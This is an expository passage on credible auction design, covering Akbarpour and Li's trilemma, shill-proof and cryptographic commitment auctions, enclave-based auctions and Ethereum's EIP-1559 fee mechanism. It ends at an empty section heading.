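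The ascending auction is a less obvious case, because it looks easy for an auctioneer to invent bids over the telephone. She raises the price in steps, each time asking the bidders to accept the new price or quit, and the last one left wins at the current price. Suppose she believes each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If she offered the object to a single buyer at price $p$, she would sell it with probability $(10-p)/10$, and her expected revenue $p(10-p)/10$ would be highest at $p = 5$. She therefore starts the auction at a reserve price of 5.

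Bob quits as soon as the price passes 5, and under the rules Alice gets the object for about 5. The auctioneer could instead tell Alice that someone has offered 8. Alice would pay 8, but the auctioneer knows only that Alice's value is above 5. She therefore expects Alice to accept with probability 0.4, for an average revenue of 3.2. A smaller lie that raises the price to 6 would succeed with probability 0.8, for an average of 4.8. Both are worse than the 5 she gets by stopping.

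This calculation depends on the reserve. As Akbarpour and Li put it, "the ascending auction is credible because it is optimal." If the auction had started at zero and Bob had quit at 2, an invented bid that raised the price to 5 would succeed five times in eight and earn 3.125 on average instead of 2.

Their proof generalizes this point. In an ascending auction, a bidder's best strategy is to stay in until the price exceeds his value, and this remains true under any safe deviation. If some safe deviation raised expected revenue, the auctioneer could announce it as the rules of a new auction. The bidders would behave the same way, and she would earn more. But her original auction already had the highest possible expected revenue, so no such deviation exists.

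### The trilemma

Akbarpour and Li combine these results for the sale of one object. They call an auction static if each bidder acts once, without learning anything about what the others have done, and strategy-proof if each bidder has a dominant strategy. An optimal auction maximizes expected revenue among those in which bidders take part voluntarily and have an incentive to behave as intended. No optimal auction is static, strategy-proof and credible, provided that:

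- bidders know their own values, which are independent of one another and come from the same distribution;
- only the winner pays;
- the distribution is regular, meaning that $\theta - \frac{1-F(\theta)}{f(\theta)}$ increases with $\theta$, where $F(\theta)$ is the probability of a value below $\theta$ and $f$ is the density.

In the example with values from 0 to 10, the expression in the last condition equals $2\theta - 10$, which is zero at the optimal reserve of 5. Regularity stops the auctioneer from wanting a higher reserve once she learns that a bidder's value is above the current price.

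| Auction, with optimal reserve | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes |

Any two of the three properties single out one auction from the first three rows. For the ascending auction, this also requires a finite list of possible values, a fixed rule for ties and no unnecessarily indirect questions. In the Dutch auction, the price falls until a bidder accepts it. The auctioneer then has to sell to that bidder at that price, so it is too late to cheat.

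If losing bidders may also have to pay, other static auctions become credible, including some in which everyone pays their bid. If bidders' values come from different distributions, the auctioneer wants a different reserve price for each, but an ascending auction adjusted for these differences is still credible and strategy-proof.

The trilemma also limits the revelation principle, because an auctioneer who collects everyone's private information can exploit it. In the second-price auction, the auctioneer learns that Alice's value is 10 and uses it against her, whereas in the ascending auction the auctioneer learns only that Alice will pay more than Bob. Akbarpour and Li show that in every credible auction, a bidder who can win without acting again already knows exactly what he would pay. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg,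 2020) shows that cryptography offers a way around the trilemma.

### Pickpockets and counterfeit copies

Akbarpour and Li treat what a bidder observes about the outcome as a physical fact that the auctioneer can't alter. They explain in a footnote that this means she cannot pay thieves to pick the bidders' pockets, or forge copies of the object so that several people each buy one. In Hurwicz's true game she could do both. A buyer with a good forgery believes he has won and paid the right price, so his observation looks innocent even though it is false.

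As the footnote indicates, the model still assumes that each bidder correctly learns whether he has the object and how much he has paid. The model also excludes every deviation that a bidder would notice. It doesn't include a court or specify what would happen to an auctioneer who charged Alice 11, so something outside the model has to make the risk of detection enough to deter him.

Bidders might catch more cheating if they shared everything they saw. Akbarpour and Li consider groups that do this after the auction, so that the auctioneer needs one story that satisfies the whole group. This makes cheating harder, but the second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders share. If even one doesn't, the auctioneer can misrepresent what he bid.

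An auctioneer with no reason to cheat is also hard to find. The economist William Vickrey suggested in 1961 that sellers could hire a third party with no stake in the result. But running an auction well takes effort, and commissions that rise with the sale price motivate auction houses to make it. Akbarpour and Li conclude that it is hard to employ someone both neutral and well motivated. Reputation helps only if bidders eventually find out about cheating, and safe deviations are by definition those a bidder can't detect at the time. Advertisers who bid in thousands of online auctions might notice a statistical pattern, but a government may sell a telephone company only once, which leaves bidders no pattern to notice.

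A seller can also cheat by bidding in her own auction under another name. Komo, Kominers and Roughgarden (2024), in *Shill-Proof Auctions*, call an auction weakly shill-proof if such fake bids don't profit the seller on average, and strongly shill-proof if they wouldn't profit even a seller who knew everyone's value. The ascending auction with an optimal reserve is only weakly shill-proof, because a seller who knew that Alice's value was 10 would use fake bids to push the price to just under 10. In a Dutch auction, a fake bid ends the sale and leaves the seller with her own object and no money. When every bidder's actions are public, the Dutch auction is the only optimal auction that is strongly shill-proof. Komo and colleagues also prove that every strongly shill-proof optimal auction is credible, and that every credible optimal auction is weakly shill-proof. Others have studied fake bids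 in auctions for space on a blockchain, where miners act as the auctioneers.

### A seller with a private cost

In Akbarpour and Li's model, everyone knows the seller's best reserve price. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, give the seller a private cost of parting with the object, such as what a house is worth to its owner. Her best reserve depends on this cost, so bidders can't tell whether she is quoting her best reserve or a different one. A deviation is now safe if, for each bidder, some combination of the other bidders' values and the seller's cost would explain what that bidder sees.

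Their example has two bidders, each with a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a seller whose cost is either 0 or 0.7. If her cost is 0.7, she should set a reserve of 2, because a single buyer would pay that price half the time, for an average profit of 0.65, whereas a price of 1 would always be accepted but earn only 0.3. If her cost is 0, she sets a reserve of 1 and accepts bids of 1 or 5/3.

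A bidder with a value of 2 bids 5/3 when the reserve is 1. He wins three times in four and gains 1/3 each time he wins, for an average of 1/4. If he bid 1, he would gain 1 when he won but win only one time in four, which also averages 1/4.

Suppose that the seller's cost is 0. She tells bidder 1 that the reserve is 1, and he bids 5/3. If she follows the rules, she gets 5/3 whatever bidder 2 does. Instead, she tells bidder 2 that the reserve is 2. If his value is 2, he bids 2 and wins. If his value is 1, he stays out and she sells to bidder 1 after all. Her expected revenue is

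$$\tfrac12 \times 2 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac53 = \tfrac{11}{6},$$

which is 1/6 more than under the rules. Bidder 2 sees what an honest seller with a cost of 0.7 would have shown him. If bidder 1 loses, he can suppose that his rival also bid 5/3 and won the tie. The deviation is therefore safe, and this optimal first-price auction is no longer credible.

Once bidder 1 expects the seller to use his bid as leverage against bidder 2, he bids less, and the seller ends up worse off than if she could have committed not to use it that way.

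In this simple example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of 2, which would bring in just as much on average. That no longer works when values and costs can be anything between 0 and 1. Banchio and colleagues prove that the seller then almost always has a profitable safe deviation from the optimal first-price auction. If one of the earlier bids beats the reserve, she quotes the last bidder a higher reserve. If none does, she quotes him a slightly lower one. He doesn't know that his rivals have dropped out, so he still bids as if he had to beat them.

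They then prove that no static auction is both optimal and credible when the seller's cost is private. If only the winner pays and the rules treat all bidders alike, the only credible static auctions are first-price auctions in which the permitted bids don't depend on the seller's cost. In these auctions, the seller can use her private information only at the end, by refusing to sell if the highest bid is below her cost.

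### Why the ascending auction survives and the Dutch auction may not

Suppose that bidder 1 has accepted every price up to 6, and the seller has not yet called bidder 2. In a first-price auction, bidder 1's bid of 6 would be final, so the seller could get more only from bidder 2 and would gain by demanding more than 6 from him. In an ascending auction, she can go back to bidder 1. If bidder 2 is willing to beat 6, she can ask bidder 1 for more and let the two compete. If she immediately demanded 8 from bidder 2, she might drive away someone who would have paid 7, and lose the competition that would have raised bidder 1's price. After calling the bidders out of order, she therefore does best to continue as in an ordinary ascending auction.

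The auctioneer also gains nothing by lying about her cost, because a bidder in an ascending auction stays in until the price exceeds his value, whatever her cost is. The earlier proof therefore still works, and Banchio and colleagues show that an ascending auction with the right reserve for each cost is optimal and credible.

In a Dutch auction, a bidder's choice depends on how many rivals he thinks he has and where he thinks the price will stop falling. Suppose the seller's cost is 0.7, so her reserve is 2, and every bidder but the last has declined to pay it. If she follows the rules, the last bidder pays 2 half the time and her expected profit is 0.65. She can instead pretend to have a cost of 0 and a reserve of 1. The last bidder thinks he still has competition. With three bidders in the auction, he pays about 1.86 if his value is 2, and 1 if his value is 1. Her expected profit is then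 about 0.73, so she prefers to cheat.

### Public announcements and side deals

To cheat, the seller in the 11/6 example has to quote different reserves to the two bidders. Announcing one reserve publicly before talking to either prevents this and makes the optimal first-price auction credible again. Banchio and colleagues add that she could also announce a common deadline, such as noon on Sunday, and accept no bids before then. She could then quote reserves in private, because she would have no bids to exploit yet. Publishing all the bids and the bidders' names afterwards would make even the second-price auction credible, as long as the seller can't invent bidders. Regulators in the United States and Canada publish this information after radio spectrum auctions.

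A public announcement doesn't stop a seller from making a private deal before it. For example, the seller with a cost of 0 could promise bidder 1 that if he bids 1.48, she will announce a reserve of 2 and, if bidder 2 doesn't meet it, sell to bidder 1 privately for 1.48. If his value is 2, he gains 0.52 half the time, an average of 0.26, compared with 0.25 under the official rules. She expects $(1.48 + 2)/2 = 1.74$ instead of 5/3. Both prefer the deal, and bidder 2 can't detect it.

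This is not a safe deviation, since bidder 1 knows that the seller is breaking the rules, but he has no reason to object. Banchio and colleagues call an auction strongly credible if it also leaves no room for such a deal between the seller and one bidder before anyone has bid. The optimal ascending auction meets this standard. Like Rahman's contract, the first-price auction with an announced reserve can fail when the enforcer colludes with someone she is meant to treat impartially.

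### Keeping the losers' values secret

Publishing bids reveals what bidders would pay, which they may not want rivals or future sellers to know. A second-price auction doesn't need all of that information. If three bidders have values of 100, 10 and 1, the auctioneer needs to know who has the highest value and that the price is 10, but not whether the third value is 1 or 2.

*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) shows that hiding a losing bidder's exact value from the auctioneer gives her an opportunity to cheat. She could start from the top and ask each bidder whether his value is at least 100, then 99, and so on down to 10. She never learns how far the third bidder's value is below the price, but she learns that the first bidder's value is 100 before she finds the price, and can charge him 100 by inventing a rival with the same value. If she starts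 from the bottom instead, the third bidder accepts 1 and refuses 2, which reveals his value exactly. This rising version resists cheating, at least if she has to sell the object.

The conflict doesn't depend on the order of the questions. Suppose two bidders have the highest possible value and the auctioneer is questioning a third. If the third bidder's value is any lower, he loses and his value doesn't affect the price, so privacy requires him to give the same answer for all lower values. The first informative question can therefore only separate the highest value from all the rest. Once a bidder reveals that he has the highest value, the auctioneer can predict all his later answers. She questions the others as usual, and if that bidder wins, she sends him the messages he would have received against the strongest possible rival and charges him accordingly.

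Nakamura and Okamoto prove this impossibility for any fixed procedure of private questions that carries out the second-price rule, with at least three bidders and three possible values. Their result is stronger because their test is weaker than ordinary credibility, ruling out only safe deviations that never reduce revenue and sometimes raise it. They assume that the seller can't add fictitious bidders or collude with real ones.

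### When the seller can charge more than the bid

In all these models, a bidder can be sure he will never pay more than the rules could require, given what he has told the seller. *Very Credible Auction* (Sornwanee, 2026) drops this protection. Its motivating example is digital platforms that casually collect information from users and may sell it to other companies that set prices much later. The seller in the model doesn't commit to any pricing rule. She receives a message from each bidder, chooses one bidder, and makes him a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at any price she likes. He accepts if the object is worth at least that much to him.

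The first-price auction with several bidders fails this test. When two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, each bids half their value in equilibrium. Alice's bid of 5 reveals that her value is 10, and the seller can ask for 10. In Akbarpour and Li's model this isn't a safe deviation, because Alice would notice. She notices here too, but has no better option than to accept. She could say in advance that she'll refuse to pay more than her bid, but Sornwanee argues that nobody should believe her, especially if the offer comes later or through an intermediary. If she expects to pay her full value, she has no reason to reveal it through her bid.

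Sornwanee proves that with only one bidder and at most countably many possible messages, no message can affect the price. The seller always asks for 5, the price she would choose if the bidder had told her nothing. The result also assumes that she can make only one offer, so she can't come back with a lower price after the bidder refuses.

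## Replacing trust in the auctioneer with cryptography and secure hardware

An auctioneer who lies about the second-highest bid makes it up after reading the real bids. She would lose this advantage if every bid, including her own fake ones, became final before she could read any of them. Ferreira and Weinberg used this idea in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* to design an optimal, strategy-proof auction that is also credible for many distributions of values. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma rules out that combination when each bidder acts only once. An ascending auction achieves it but may need a very large number of rounds, while Ferreira and Weinberg's auction needs two.

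### Committing to a bid without revealing it

A commitment scheme is a function that turns a message $m$ and a random number $r$ into a commitment $c$. The sender hands over $c$ first and opens it later by revealing $m$ and $r$, which anyone can check by recomputing $c$. The scheme is hiding if $c$ reveals nothing about $m$, and binding if the sender can't open $c$ to a different message.

In one such scheme, Pedersen's, the commitment is the remainder when $c = g^m h^r$ is divided by a fixed large number. For a small example, suppose that number is 23, with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$. A bid of 5 with random number 4 gives $2^5 \times 3^4 = 2592$, which leaves a remainder of 16. A bid of 7 with random number 1 gives $2^7 \times 3 = 384$, which also leaves 16. Any bid from 0 to 10 can produce 16 with the right random number, so somebody who sees only the 16 learns nothing about the bid.

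The same ambiguity would let a cheating bidder open her commitment as either 5 or 7 if she could find the random number for each. To do that, she needs to know which power of 2 leaves the same remainder as 3. With a divisor of 23, she can quickly find that $2^8 = 256$ does, but real schemes use numbers so large that the search should be infeasible. Whoever chooses $h$ could know the right power in advance, so each bidder chooses the $h$ for the commitments he receives.

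The basic scheme also lets the auctioneer turn Alice's commitment into a commitment to a lower bid without knowing what she bid. If she sends 16, the auctioneer can halve it to 8, which commits to a bid one lower than hers. Once Alice opens her commitment with 5 and 4, the auctioneer can open the altered copy with 4 and 4 and charge her 4. Adding digital signatures to Pedersen's scheme makes it non-malleable, meaning that it prevents such copying.

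### The two-round auction

The auction in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Each bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to his bid, and she forwards all the commitments to all the bidders.
2. Each bidder opens his commitment, and she forwards the opened bids.
3. She runs a second-price auction with the optimal reserve on the opened bids.

Bidders can't tell which of the other bidders are real, so the auctioneer can still submit fake bids. If she had to open them all, they wouldn't help her, because a fake bid chosen before she knew any of the real bids would only raise the reserve above its best level. But nobody can force her to open them, so the auction needs a rule for unopened bids. If the auction stopped, anyone could sabotage it by committing to a bid and never opening it. If it restarted, the auctioneer would already know some of the bids. The simple version therefore treats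 unopened bids as zero, which lets her commit to several fake bids and open only the useful ones.

Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best reserve price is 0.5, which he meets half the time, so an honest auctioneer earns 0.25 on average. Now suppose the auctioneer commits to a fake bid of 0.75. If he bids more than that, she opens the fake bid and he pays 0.75. If he bids between 0.5 and 0.75, she hides the fake bid and he pays the reserve price.

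| Bidder's value | Chance | Fake bid of 0.75 | Revenue, no fine | Revenue, fine of 0.25 | Revenue, fine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 | Opened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | Hidden | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.25 | Opened | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average | | | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

Without a fine, cheating earns the auctioneer 0.3125. With enough fake bids at different levels, she could charge the bidder almost his full value whenever it exceeded the reserve, earning nearly 0.375 on average.

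Ferreira and Weinberg's deferred revelation auction fixes this by fining anyone who commits to a bid and doesn't open it. The fine goes to the winning bidder, who can check that he has received it, rather than to the auctioneer, who would be paying herself.

A fine of 0.25 removes the gain from a fake bid of 0.75 but not from smaller lies. A fake bid of 0.625 would still earn about 0.266. In general, if the fake bid is $0.5 + d$ and the fine is $f$, with $f$ no larger than 0.5, hiding the fake bid whenever that allows a sale earns

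$$(0.5 + d)(0.5 - d) + d(0.5 - f) = 0.25 + d(0.5 - f - d).$$

This exceeds 0.25 whenever $d$ is between 0 and $0.5 - f$, so some lie is profitable until the fine reaches 0.5, the reserve price.

### Why the size of the fine depends on very high values

For a large class of distributions, a fine equal to the reserve is enough for any number of bidders. The proof uses the virtual value $\varphi(v)$, which must increase with a bidder's value $v$ for a distribution to be regular. In any strategy-proof auction, expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, and an optimal auction maximizes this.

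A distribution is $\alpha$-strongly regular if the virtual value rises by at least $\alpha$ for every unit that the value rises. In the example, $\varphi(v) = 2v - 1$, so $\alpha$ is 2. The virtual value is zero at the reserve $r$, so if $\alpha$ is at least 1, $\varphi(v)$ is at least $v - r$ for every value above the reserve. When the auctioneer has to hide a fake bid to make a sale, she collects at most $v$ and pays a fine of $r$. She keeps at most $v - r$, which is no more than the winner's virtual value, so on average she does no better than in the honest auction. Ganesh and Zhang (2025) give this version of the proof in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, and also show that a smaller fine fails when values follow an exponential distribution.

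If $\alpha$ is below 1, very high values are more common, and the result also depends on how messages are sent. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023) compares sending every message through the auctioneer with sending it over a public channel, where everyone sees it at once.

| Distribution of values | Auctioneer relays messages | Public broadcast |
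|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ at least 1, such as uniform or exponential | Credible if the fine equals the reserve | Credible if the fine equals the reserve |
| $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, such as some Pareto distributions | Credible with one bidder; with more, sometimes only approximately credible | Credible with a larger fine |
| Regular, but $\alpha$ is 0 | Not always credible, whatever the fine | Not always credible, whatever the fine |

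"Approximately credible" means that honesty earns at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of what any undetectable deviation would. The auctioneer can make $\varepsilon$ as small as she likes, but the fine grows as she does so. Public broadcast removes the approximation, though the fine can still be large. Write $k$ for $1/\alpha$. Chitra and colleagues show that with $n$ bidders, a sufficient fine is the reserve multiplied by

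$$(nk)^{k-1}\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^{k}.$$

For ten bidders and $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 80 times the reserve. Ganesh and Zhang note that the formula may require much more than necessary.

Ferreira and Weinberg's example of complete failure has a single bidder whose value exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x$, for every $x$ above 1. Any price $p$ then earns $p \times 1/p = 1$ on average. Suppose the fine is $L$ and the auctioneer commits to ten fake bids, the lowest at $100L$ and each later one 100 times the one before. If the bidder's value is below all of them, she opens them all and sells nothing. Otherwise she opens those below his value and hides the rest.

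She pays fines only when his value exceeds $100L$, which happens with probability $1/(100L)$. The fines total at most $10L$, so they cost her at most 0.1 on average. Each fake bid works almost like a separate price and brings in about 0.99. Her expected revenue is therefore at least 9.8, compared with 1 if she is honest, and more fake bids would raise it without limit. A larger fine doesn't prevent this, because she can place all the fake bids higher.

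Essaidi and colleagues proposed an ascending version that works even for these distributions. Bidders commit at the start, and the price then rises in large steps, for example by doubling. Bidders must add to their deposits to stay in, so hiding a fake bid becomes more expensive as the price rises. If everyone still in the auction quits between one price and the next, they open their bids to determine the winner. The average number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of bidders, but the worst case has no fixed limit.

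### When the auctioneer controls the messages

The relayed auction is weaker because bidders must rely on the auctioneer to tell them who else is bidding and when the first round ended. In an example from Chitra and colleagues, the auctioneer tells one buyer at 10:00 p.m. that commitments have closed, and he opens his bid at 10:10. At 10:20 she sends a second buyer a new fake commitment based on the first buyer's bid. She waits until 11:00 to tell the second buyer that commitments have closed. Each buyer sees a sequence of messages that an honest auctioneer could have sent.

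On a public channel, the auctioneer can't withhold or delay anyone else's commitments. She can still add fake ones, but only before any bids are opened. A public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, can serve as such a channel. The auction then depends on the blockchain to publish every bidder's commitment in time.

### Several items

Selling more than one item gives the auctioneer new ways to cheat. With three identical items for sale, she could announce four and have one of her fake bidders win the extra one. Ganesh and Zhang prove that honesty is still her best policy under public broadcast and the same fine as for a single item, if the feasible sets of bidders (those who can all win together) form a matroid. In a matroid, any subset of a feasible set is also feasible, and if one feasible set is larger than another, some bidder from the larger set can join the smaller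 one and leave it feasible. An auction of identical items satisfies this condition if each bidder can win at most one.

In a matroid, hiding a fake bid never raises a real bidder's price. Outside matroids, it can. For example, suppose a hall has two rooms. A real bidder wants one room, a fake bidder X wants the other, and a fake bidder Y wants the whole hall. Values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so the reserve is 1, and the fine is 5. The auctioneer commits to a bid of 7 from each of X and Y.

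If she opens both, X's bid matches Y's, and the real bidder pays only the reserve of 1. If his value is above 7, she hides X's bid instead, so he has to beat Y by himself and pays 7. After the fine she keeps 2, twice what she would have earned honestly. She can do the same with any fine $f$ by setting the fake bids to $f + 2$.

Even in a matroid, private messages can let the auctioneer profit from fake bids if she destroys the fines and sends bidders proof that she did, instead of paying the fines to the winners. She can show the same fake bid to two bidders who don't know about each other. If hiding that bid lets both of them win, she pays one fine for two sales. With $k$ items, a fine of $k$ times the reserve is enough to prevent this.

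### Computing power and deposits

These proofs assume that the auctioneer can't break the commitment scheme, so Ferreira and Weinberg call their auction "computationally credible". If she could open one commitment as several different bids, she would wait for the real bidder to reveal his bid, then open her own commitment as a fake bid just below it. She would never have to hide a bid, so she would never pay the fine.

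The fine must also be collectable. In the private version, a winner would notice if he didn't receive the fine, but nothing in the model forces an auctioneer to pay it if she is willing to be caught. The blockchain versions collect a deposit from every bidder in advance. In Ganesh and Zhang's auction, a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) destroys the deposit of anyone who doesn't open a bid. Honest bidders must deposit the same amount, and they lose it if their connection fails between the two rounds.

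Bidders could try to replace the auctioneer by computing the result jointly. Cryptographers have designed protocols for this, but most require a majority of participants to be honest. An online auctioneer can create thousands of fake bidders and so control a majority.

### Running the auction inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps a program and its data hidden from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. The chip can sign a report that identifies the program, so people elsewhere can check what is running before they send it anything. An auctioneer could use an enclave to commit to a program that she can neither alter nor look inside.

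Gebele, Mutzel and colleagues (2025) built an auction of this type in *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains*. The enclave gives each bidder a separate blockchain address, and they bid by sending money to it. After the deadline, the enclave looks up the balances, picks the largest and signs the transfers that pay the seller and refund the losers. Bidders don't have to come back to reveal their bids, and they can't withdraw them.

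This design places a lot of trust in one chip. Attackers have induced hardware errors in enclaves, forged their signed reports, and extracted information from side effects such as memory access patterns. Gebele and colleagues assume that such attacks rarely expose a complete key. If an attack did expose one, breaching a single enclave could let the attacker steal all the money in the auction. The enclave also gets the balances from outside services, and if these collude to misreport them, it will select the wrong winner even though its computation is correct.

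Even secure hardware doesn't help if the auctioneer can bypass it. *From PBS to ePBS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the market for building blocks on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. For each block, a participant called the proposer sells the right to choose its contents to specialist firms called builders. In a design planned for Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, builders can send signed bids directly to the proposer, who can then wait and show one builder's bid to another to provoke a higher offer. Builders who expect this start with lower bids. In simulations based on data from the two largest builders, this could reduce both the proposer's revenue and the chance that the builder with the most valuable block won.

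Liu and colleagues suggest that the proposer put her policy into an enclave before any bids arrive. The policy determines when to stop and which bids to disclose. In small examples with two builders, five possible values and five possible bids, the best policies they found raised the proposer's revenue by about 25 percent over a first-price auction. Her revenue was still lower than if she could commit to any rules she chose, because the enclave can't change Ethereum's rule that winners pay their bids.

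The enclave needs the proposer's signing key to act for her, but she can still sign a block herself. She can also accept bids that builders send her directly. To prevent this, the enclave would need exclusive control of the key, or an outside gatekeeper would have to block direct bids. The 25 percent gain therefore depends on the hardware working and the proposer not bypassing it.

### Facts that the hardware can't check

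Markets for shared computing and network capacity have an additional problem, because the operator needs to know how much capacity there is. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to these markets. In its example, a server can supply up to two units to each of two customers, but only three in total. One customer bids 10 per unit and gets two units, and the other bids 5 and gets one. The first pays 5, which is the second's bid for the extra unit it would otherwise have had. If the operator pretends that the second bid 6, the first pays 6 and can't tell that anything is wrong.

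To prevent this, Lovén and colleagues have customers broadcast their own bids in an ascending auction. The operator publishes the capacity figures that determine who wins and proves, for example with an enclave, that these figures follow from a description of the network fixed in advance. Everyone can then recompute the result.

These checks catch fake customers only if somebody independent of the operator has fixed the list of real ones. In simulations, the checks rejected a bid from outside the list in all 1,200 rounds, but the same bid passed every time when there was no list. Under the ordinary sealed-bid rules, a well-chosen fake bid earned the operator between 1.4 and 2.3 percent of the total value the market created, usually by raising the real winners' prices without winning anything. The deferred revelation auction needs no such list because it makes fake bids expensive to hide instead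 of trying to exclude them.

The proof also can't show that the supplier offered all its capacity. Suppose a supplier has two units that cost it nothing to provide, and Alice and Bob each want one, with values of 10 and 5. If it offers both units, neither customer deprives the other of anything, so under the second-price rule they pay nothing. If it offers only one, Alice pays 5 and Bob goes without. A supplier that keeps a share of the payments therefore gains by withholding a unit, and the enclave would still correctly certify the auction of the other. Lovén and colleagues show that neither public commitments nor sending the payments directly to suppliers prevents this withholding.

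## Ethereum's transaction fee auction and payments made outside the protocol

Blockchains have a weakness like the one that lets a supplier withhold capacity from a certified auction. Ethereum users compete to get their transactions into the next block, which has limited space. The blockchain's software calculates what each user pays, so nobody can overcharge a user the way an auctioneer can overcharge Alice. But one participant still chooses which transactions go into the block. Researchers call this participant the miner, although Ethereum no longer uses mining.

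Users normally broadcast their transactions and bids publicly. The miner reads them, selects some, and can add transactions of her own. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024), in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, divide the rules by who carries them out. Users choose their bids, the miner chooses which transactions to include, and the blockchain determines which of those are confirmed and what they pay. The miner, who has her own interests, therefore carries out some of the auction's rules, and software carries out the rest.

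### How EIP-1559 sets a price

Ethereum used to run a first-price auction for each block, as Bitcoin still does, so users had to guess what others would bid. A second-price auction wouldn't have helped because, as *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) points out, the miner would insert a fake bid just below the highest real one.

Ethereum now uses a fee rule called EIP-1559. The protocol sets a price for each block based on the previous block's price and how full that block was, aiming for blocks that are half full on average. Every user whose transaction is included pays this price, and the protocol burns the money, removing it from circulation. The miner receives a fixed reward for producing the block.

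Users can also offer the miner a tip and set a cap on their total payment. If the price is 20 and a user offers a tip of 3 with a cap of 22, the user pays 22, of which the protocol burns 20 and the miner gets 2. When the block has room for everyone willing to pay the price, users tend to offer very small tips. When it doesn't, they compete through tips, and the rule turns back into a first-price auction with a minimum price. Chung and colleagues counted 5,840 full blocks among the 256,595 that Ethereum produced between January 1 and February 5, 2024, or about 2.3 percent.

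### Dishonest users, dishonest miners and collusion

In 2020 the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden proposed three requirements for a fee mechanism, each of which allows for more kinds of misbehavior.

A transaction fee mechanism should be incentive compatible for users. EIP-1559 meets this requirement as long as the block has room, because no user's bid affects the price. When the block is full, a user's best tip depends on what others offer, so the mechanism is no longer incentive compatible.

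The miner should also have no reason to leave out bids or insert fake ones. This resembles credibility, but credibility only requires that an auctioneer have no reason to cheat in ways that no bidder can detect, while a miner must have no reason to produce any other block that the software would accept. Under EIP-1559, when the block has room, the miner earns no fees, whichever transactions she includes, and she pays the burned price for any fake transaction she inserts. Following the rules is therefore one of her best choices, although she would also lose nothing by leaving out a user's transaction.

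Finally, the miner and users should not be able to gain by colluding, and burning the money helps prevent this. Suppose the price is 0.2 and a user values inclusion at 0.1. If the miner kept the price, she could tell him to pay it and then refund him 0.15, leaving each of them 0.05 better off. If the protocol burns the 0.2, they would together lose 0.2 to gain 0.1. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, prove that for a block with room for one transaction, any collusion-resistant mechanism that doesn't use randomness must burn its reserve price in full.

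EIP-1559 meets all three requirements when the block has room. Adding the miner and her possible accomplices to the model therefore led to a stronger guarantee in that case, and to impossibility theorems for blocks that can fill up.

These theorems use two definitions of collusion. Suppose Alice values the only place in a block at 10, Bob values it at 5, and the block uses a second-price auction. The miner can pay Bob to bid 9, which makes Alice pay 9 instead of 5. The miner and Bob together gain 4, but Alice loses 4, so the three of them together gain nothing. Roughgarden's definition rules out only gains to the miner and all the users combined, so it doesn't rule this out. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi's stricter definition also rules out gains to the miner and a few users at the expense of others.

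Chung and Shi proved in 2023 that, under their definition of collusion resistance, a mechanism for finite blocks can be both collusion-resistant and incentive compatible for users only if it never includes anyone's transaction. Chung and colleagues then showed that, even under the weaker definition, no mechanism that asks users to bid their true values meets Roughgarden's three requirements when blocks are finite, with or without randomness. They also found a contrived mechanism that meets all three by asking users to bid something other than their true values.

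Gafni and Yaish explain the conflict for auctions that sell a block's only place without using randomness. To be truthful and resist collusion, such an auction must be a second-price auction with a burned reserve. But as in Akbarpour and Li's sealed-bid auctions, the miner has a reason to cheat unless the price depends only on the winner's bid. Only a mechanism that never sells the place satisfies both conditions.

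### The entry-fee threat

All these results assume the miner can only choose what goes into the block, with or without accomplices. In 2024, Ganesh and colleagues also allowed her to run any auction outside the protocol. For example, she could announce that she will exclude transactions from anyone who doesn't first pay her an entry fee. On Ethereum, she could even collect this fee through the official tip.

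Suppose that each user's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the burned price is 0.2, and the block has room for everyone. If the miner demands a fee $\gamma$ and users believe her, a user pays when his value is at least $0.2 + \gamma$. Her expected revenue per user is

$$\gamma(0.8 - \gamma),$$

which is highest at $\gamma = 0.4$, where it equals 0.16. The averages per user are:

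| | No entry fee | Entry fee of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inclusion | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Amount burned | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Miner's revenue from fees | 0 | 0.16 |
| User's gain | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The block producer's threat takes money from users and prices some of them out, but EIP-1559 still passes the earlier tests. Her block earns her no more on-chain than an honest one would, and the threat doesn't count as profitable collusion because it reduces her and the users' combined gain from 0.32 to 0.24.

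The threat works only if users believe it, so the model assumes the miner can commit to her outside auction. Carrying out the threat costs her nothing in the ideal version of EIP-1559, but in practice she would lose the tip of anyone she left out. The model also covers only a single block, and a user who can wait for another miner's block has less reason to pay. The result shows that EIP-1559's guarantee doesn't cover such threats, but it isn't evidence that miners make them.

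### Resisting outside auctions or resisting collusion

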